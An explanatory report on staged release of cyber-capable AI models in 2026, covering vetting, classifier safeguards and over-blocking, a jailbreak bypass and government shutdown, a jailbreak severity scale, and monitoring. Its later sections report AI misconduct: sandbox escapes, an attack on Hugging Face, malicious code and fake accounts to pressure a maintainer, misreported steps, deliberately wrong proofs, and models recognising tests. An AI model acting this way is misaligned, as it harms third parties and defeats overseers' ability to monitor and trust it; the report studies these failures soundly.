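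Since October, applicants to Anthropic's programme have been able to consult published criteria that set out what evidence each tier requires and how long a decision should take. However, the rules list no independent appeal. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

### Who was left out?

The first named partners were mostly large American companies, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, warned that AI-assisted attacks could hit smaller companies hardest because they may be unable to keep up. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At that point it had given access to about 200 organisations, at most 0.2% of that number.

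It widened access in several steps:

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 for existing users, and the guarded Fable 5 for the public |
| August | Results of Mythos 5 scans for Enterprise customers, who did not get direct access to the model |
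| October | Applications open for three tiers, with individuals eligible for Defense Access |

A US government order interrupted the expansion after the June launch by suspending access to Mythos 5. Anthropic at first restored access only for a set of American organisations. A foreign hospital or power company that relies on such a programme can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

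Small organisations can now apply, but vetting still favours established ones. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and recent evidence of its work. These rules keep out criminals with newly registered companies, but also some honest newcomers. Independent researchers can use Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access, but most attack tasks are blocked. OpenAI's individual members get fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra. In September, OpenAI planned to expand access to Astra's security abilities through Daybreak Blue, but it was still working on this in November.

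Developers can also help defenders without giving them the model. OSS Scanner offers free scans to volunteer projects. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for groups that secure open-source software, including by fixing live flaws. The fund addresses the slowest step more directly than the original partnership did. However, it pays in Claude credits, which can cover help writing patches but not a maintainer's time to check them.

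### Insiders and a first-day leak

Vetting an organisation does not guarantee that everyone connected with it will follow the rules. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online chat gained access without permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The group used information from an earlier leak about the company's practices to guess where the model was.

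The Next Web reports that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that Anthropic was investigating access through a supplier's systems. The group had reportedly not carried out any cyberattacks. More worryingly, its members still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, and Anthropic could cut them off only after it knew about them.

Lindner thought a leak was almost inevitable, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must have obtained the model, though a leak to hobbyists is weak evidence of that.

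The chance of misuse or a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Anthropic moved Glasswing members to its Specialized Access tier, which allows up to 25 users per organisation. If 200 organisations filled every place, 5,000 people would have access. Suppose that each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of misusing or leaking that access in a year. The chance of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%, compared with about 0.25% for a single organisation with 25 users. A limit on users per organisation therefore does less for overall safety as the number of organisations grows.

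Developers watch for misuse by monitoring how selected users use the model. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can do this. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme for internal work with no data retained. They may have good reasons to keep their security work confidential, but Anthropic then has less evidence with which to catch a dishonest employee at one of them.

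Anthropic's August approach reduces the risk in another way, by giving users the results of the model's work without letting them direct it. A product might run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested patch or a security alert, so that an employee could not ask it to write an exploit. This would suit a hospital that mainly needs its software repaired, but a professional tester who has to prove that an attack works would still need direct access.

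## How much legitimate use should safeguards block, and how serious is a bypass?

A developer that offers a powerful model to everyone cannot vet each customer, so it has to block dangerous requests instead. No filter does this perfectly, and a stricter one stops more attackers but also blocks more requests from honest programmers and doctors. Anthropic chose a strict filter for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but three days after the launch, a US government order took the model offline because Amazon researchers had found a way past the filter.

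### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone on 9 June, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted for the vetted members of Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a senior product manager at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5 at launch. As a result, some legitimate scientific and security requests would not reach the model.

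Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user got a notice. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that this was far better for the user than a refusal. The fallback also reduces the harm from false positives, since someone with a harmless question still gets a good answer.

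Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's September update, describes two-stage cyber screening. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges, including attacks written by automated red-teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks because they enable the most widespread abuse.

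To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. This change could matter more to a bank or a hospital than an occasional weaker answer.

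In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no hand-over to Opus 4.8. This is a share of sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would include at least one flag.

The figure also averages over very different users. If security specialists and biologists accounted for 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of their sessions and still leave 96% of the total uninterrupted. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 handed routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These were one expert's early impressions, but they suggest that the classifiers often interrupted the defenders Anthropic wanted to help.

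### The safety margin

Anthropic knew that it was blocking harmless requests. A classifier in effect rates how dangerous each request looks, and the developer sets the level at which requests are blocked. Blocking only clearly harmful requests would miss attackers who disguise theirs, so Anthropic also blocks a range of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

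The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful. A user who gets slightly past the classifier may receive answers only to the harmless requests that the margin blocks, not to the dangerous ones beyond it.

After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers were and were not meant to stop. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
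|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spyware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attacks to test a system, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
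| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to incidents, analysing malware | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

Prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders. Some have defensive uses, but Anthropic considers the possible harm too great. Many security professionals do high-risk dual-use work in their jobs, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. More accurate classifiers cannot establish either, so Anthropic also needs vetted access.

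By this list, the incident response that Lee described was benign, and the classifiers should have let it through.

### Why most flags are false alarms

As with the detector for GPT-2's text, even a fairly accurate classifier will mostly raise false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 9,999 harmless requests.

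| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 requests the classifier blocks, about 10,000 are harmless and only 99, slightly less than 1 in 100, are harmful. A developer that closed an account after a single flag would ban about 100 honest customers for each attacker.

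A second check can remove most false flags. Suppose another classifier, equally accurate and with independent errors, examines only the flagged requests. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 harmful ones and wrongly confirm about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about half of the final flags would be right. One more harmful request would get through. Two real classifiers would do less well, because they tend to make mistakes on the same requests. Still, the example shows why a developer might screen all traffic with a check that uses little compute and then look more closely at a small part of it.

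Widening the safety margin has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer makes the original classifier stricter, so that it catches an average of 99.9 harmful requests instead of 99 but flags 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%. It would block about 40,000 more harmless requests to catch 0.9 more harmful ones, or about 44,000 for each additional harmful request caught. If each false alarm costs a user 10 cents in lost time, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request would do more than about $4,400 of damage on average.

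A working attack on a hospital could easily do more harm than blocking legitimate requests, while an explanation of a well-known flaw almost certainly would not. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on which capability the developer is blocking. For biological weapons, where the worst outcome is many deaths, a developer can justify far more false alarms than for ordinary hacking. The number also depends on the quality of the model that answers blocked requests instead, since a good answer from Opus 4.8 is less of a loss to the user than a refusal.

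### From Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to the Mythos models. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon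 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday 12 June but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that the bypass was relatively simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

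At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States, including its employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", a notice that imposes a licence requirement on a particular company, and calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

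The order did not forbid Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its other models remained available.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

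During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the reported bypass. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

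Press reports during the talks, cited by Herrera and Nolan, suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic blocked one known technique and promised to work more closely with the government, including by giving officials earlier access to its most capable models. It did not provide safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts believe that no one can.

### Was the order justified?

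Anthropic's best argument is that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration exploit. If these tests are right, anyone who wanted those results could have got them from a model that stayed online.

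Anthropic ran the tests itself, but some outsiders agreed with its view. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, and that defenders need models to do this kind of work. More than 80 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

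The government had reason to worry about more than the results in Amazon's report. In Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Amazon had shown that the safeguards could be bypassed, but not how far attackers could get. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had gone from getting single answers past the safeguards to getting parts of longer attacks in about two days, and a foreign intelligence service could spend months on the same problem.

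Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter raised the fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials had also heard alarming accounts of Mythos, the underlying model. TechSpot links the government's response to Senate testimony and to reports that Mythos had broken into classified systems at the National Security Agency (NSA). Those reports concerned Mythos without Fable's safeguards, but they help explain why officials would not dismiss a small gap in the safeguards.

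Anthropic may also have understated the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

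Trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch.

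These concerns could justify a short pause while experts investigated, but the form of the order is harder to justify. It covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a bypass because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them. It also cut off allied countries, and in practice Americans too. Sources close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the launch several times, that the two had tested Fable 5 together, and that the government had approved its release.

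Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new models. An official answered that other models did not count as national security threats because they had not passed the level set by Mythos. Under that standard, developers could release weaker models, but releasing one of Mythos's class would still be almost impossible because every known safeguard has some weakness.

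In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and had not needed a review by other departments. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still leave too much risk, but the government would need to explain why these did.

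### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of the dispute in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four axes:

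| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts or produces expert-level work |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
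| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. They cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad, easy or well known it is.

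Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component that many Java programs use. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover the flaw, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. The capability gain from doing the same today would be zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The rating falls because attackers have better tools, even though the model does the same thing.

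By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably rate as informational or close to it, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. The scale thus supports Anthropic's side of the dispute that led to it. Marginal uplift is still a sensible thing to measure, but a government that disagreed with Anthropic in June would have little reason to accept a rating that Anthropic calculated alone.

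The scale measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak can score zero even while the danger from all the models together grows. Release decisions that compare a model with its rivals have the same weakness.

A rating made soon after a discovery may also be too low, because it reflects what the first testers achieved, and they may stop once they have proved their point. Discoverability can change suddenly if someone publishes a secret technique or finds it independently. Capability gain takes longer to establish because assessors have to try the same task on many other models. Anthropic told officials on the first day that other models could match Fable 5's results, but it did not publish detailed results until 30 June. During an emergency, a government may have to act on a provisional and highly uncertain rating.

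Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. If each axis ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that gave experts major help with every kind of attack, but was secret and very hard to use, would score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A jailbreak with a moderate score on every axis would also get 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The secret one could do far more damage if it leaked to a skilled group. Assessors can raise its level, but the result then depends on their judgement as well as the formula.

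Anthropic's description of the most severe class is also odd for a scale meant to prevent harm. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms such a case, but that would be too late to prevent the first attack.

The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism. It would be more credible if an independent body assigned the scores, compared models on the same tasks and gave a range when the evidence was uncertain. But it already distinguishes the claim that someone has bypassed a safeguard from the claim that the bypass gives attackers something dangerous, which people often confuse.

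### How the blocks changed

Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards first. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier was hard to refine because researchers may need dangerous material to develop a treatment. For example, live vaccine makers grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

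In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then handed biology requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. It could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

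The size of this change shows how broad the original block was. If the requests in the tests were typical, Anthropic was willing two months later to let Fable 5 answer about 85% of the biology requests that the model had previously handed over. Blocking them at first was defensible if it let everyone else use the model sooner, but it would have been much harder to defend as a permanent policy.

Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards in July and loosened them in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change rather than better accuracy, because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocked it from looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from because they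 lack the source code. It also still blocked exploit writing and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with permission.

Anthropic's tests support letting Fable 5.1 find flaws but not write exploits for them. In a test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found vulnerabilities in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5, which was already available to the public, found them in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 earned the top score for developing an exploit on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only four. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws would therefore have hindered defenders and done little to stop attackers. Blocking it from writing exploits made more sense, because Opus 5 was clearly worse at that, though it could write some.

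Anthropic also had a commercial reason to relax the safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.1 still had a wider safety margin than Opus 5 because it was better at hacking, and it blocked more defensive coding.

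The 60% and 85% figures measure how much less often the safeguards intervene, not how many attackers get through. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of its scale, so this does not rule out a jailbreak at the next level down, high.

Anthropic also changed the 30-day retention rule. In September it announced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer's own staff. The system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn, and until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retained. Anthropic had said in June that retention was important for finding and stopping jailbreaks, so this interim arrangement gave up some protection.

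Anthropic kept both forms of the model when it released version 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos.

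## Does staged access help when the danger is the model's own conduct?

Vetting users offers little protection against a model that acts wrongly while working for an honest user. Staging can still help if the developer limits how many tasks the model does, which tools it can use and how independently it works while evidence about its conduct builds up. Those limits have to start inside the company, because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it.

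### A trustworthy user is not enough

The UK AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find. In July 2026 it was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, with internet access and the cyber safeguards turned off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

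When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when questioned separately, it often described attacking as harmful. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

Vetting can increase the harm a misbehaving model could do, because vetted users get versions with fewer safeguards and often run them on important systems, as the members of Project Glasswing did. Anthropic urged those partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Checking a customer's passport or company registration has no effect on how the model behaves, but some conditions of access do help. For example, Anthropic's rule that Red Team applicants limit outgoing network connections restricts a misbehaving model as well as a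 dishonest employee.

### Why tests miss rare failures

If a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks on average, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

| Tasks | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 54,000 | 0.54 | About 42% |
| 300,000 | 3 | About 95% |
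| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

If a model fails about once in every 100,000 tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests will probably see nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks, it will fail about ten times.

Limiting the number of tasks reduces the harm done before the developer can react. Suppose that a model fails on average once in every 100,000 tasks, and that the developer needs two days to notice a failure and withdraw the model. If the first stage allows 20,000 tasks a day, the developer should expect 0.4 more failures in the two days after the first one. With 10 million tasks a day after general release, it should expect 200 more. But the developer also learns more slowly in the first stage, where the first failure would take about five days to appear, compared with about 15 minutes after general release. At either scale, the developer learns nothing unless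 someone recognises the failure.

Limits on tools reduce the damage from each failure. For example, a model that works on a copy of a database can delete only the copy. Limits on autonomy give people more chances to step in, which matters because long tasks create additional problems. In its internal trial of a long-running model, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to something nobody would have approved.

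OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But one of the low-severity cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating depended partly on luck.

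Evidence from a restricted stage also only partly applies to the next one. Developers cannot observe how a model behaves online while it has no internet access, just as they could not learn from the small versions of GPT-2 what the large one would do. But a developer that relaxes one limit at a time can at least tell which change led to a new problem.

### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

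In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far on almost every measure, but probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk. In Anthropic's tests, misuse attempts succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour fell by more than half.

Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. Experienced guides may put clients in more danger than careless novices do, because people hire them for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, a model that is very good at hacking can do more damage the rare times it acts badly. It may also solve problems in ways that are harder for users to follow. Because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and check its work less often.

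A better-behaved model can still do more harm if it is used more and given more access. Suppose an old model does a million tasks, misbehaves in one out of 10,000, and causes $100 of damage each time. That makes 100 failures and $10,000 of damage. Its successor misbehaves a fifth as often, once in 50,000 tasks, but staff give it three million tasks and enough access that the average failure costs $1,000. It fails 60 times and causes $60,000 of damage, six times as much as the old model.

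The worst cases Anthropic reported came from early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out when he received an unexpected email from it. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs for every user despite warnings to be careful.

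Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. Its automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions, which could still mean nearly 100 attempts in a million completions. Clear cover-ups appeared in less than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, and the company found none from the final version. It was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish the tasks people gave it and had no hidden goal.

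Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. It separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt gets past monitoring and security. It leaves out harm through customers' use because so few customers had the model. Withholding the model from the public reduced that risk, but Anthropic's own staff still used it heavily, including for research, security and training other models. In that work, the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions the company was worried about, such as tampering with safety research.

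### A day's review before staff could use it

Anthropic had normally let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour review, because a misaligned model connected to staff's coding tools could damage the company's systems. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code that would have let it act by itself.

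Teams ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They tried the model on a week's worth of real coding requests from staff and looked for signs that it was hiding dangerous abilities. Security specialists also pressed it to steal its own weights, and it refused. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February.

The review found that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and that it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult mathematics. But Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only later, when it monitored staff's use of the model.

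Anthropic gave several reasons for this. Its automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that testers needed many transcripts to see it. The short review window also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. A longer review would have helped with the last two problems, but probably not much with the first.

Restricting the model to a small group made Anthropic's review safer, but the group could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model. This difficulty applies to staging in general. A small pilot with outside partners, for example, produced no reports of serious incidents, but that is what one would expect if serious incidents are rare. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and planned to repeat it for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more tests in the tools that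 staff use.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Before releasing it, the company required safeguards against misuse and separate safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in in July and added honeypots. These are tempting targets that show whether a model will attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task.

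GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Astra never tried, although it solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, after an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions, Astra never tried to get round the decision.

This is good evidence of a large improvement on a type of misconduct that had already caused harm. It is weaker evidence about other types, because OpenAI was preparing Astra for release with that incident in mind. By the rule of three, finding no misconduct in 300 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

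The improvement was much smaller in OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, perhaps because ordinary work can go wrong in many different ways. If half the flags means half the failures, Astra will fail as many times in total as Sol did once customers give it twice as many tasks. By the calculation above, a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would more likely than not be absent from a sample of this size.

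OpenAI therefore also monitors Astra in production. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever a customer uses it with tools, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while in the API the task ends. OpenAI acknowledged that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens one of its safeguards.

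The monitoring uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its research systems takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. But without monitoring, a developer would have to rely on customers to report misconduct, and customers may not notice that an agent did something extra while completing their task.

### Models that recognise tests

This testing is less informative if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably complete picture of the model's behaviour. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so it could not tell whether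 the rate was rising.

Suspecting a test does not necessarily change what a model does, but it could make the results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 29% of tests and no real tasks, testers will measure a rate of 0.71%, which is fairly close to the true rate. If a later model suspects 95% of tests, they will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Even at 29%, the error could be larger if the model is mostly suspicious of the most dramatic scenarios, because those often test for the most serious misconduct.

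The UK institute's replays raise the same problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have improved the models' conduct, or the models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. METR had a similar worry about OpenAI's models, where fewer visible incidents could mean either better behaviour or better concealment.

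Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work, as Anthropic did with its week of coding requests and OpenAI with its 54,000 tasks. In one version of its automated tests, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signs that it might be in a test. In the early stages of a staged release, the model does real tasks, which these methods can only approximate.

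A patient enough model could behave well during staged access too. Anthropic's risk assessment considers a model that avoids any noticeable misconduct for many months, even after public release, because it cannot risk getting caught. A clean record from such a model would not be evidence of good alignment. Anthropic thought such behavior very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, partly because it would have expected to see failed attempts along the way. It gave this reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases.

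### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident behind Astra's honeypot test happened during research in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a highly capable research model used only internally. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability.

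Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents escaped the sandbox and that hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the research model and describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI says nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face.

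In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the agent had gone rogue. He said that it did what it was asked to do and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". That explanation is more reassuring than one in which the model had a secret plan, but the difference mattered little to Hugging Face. It also suggests that similar incidents could happen again, because OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a common problem in training and evaluation.

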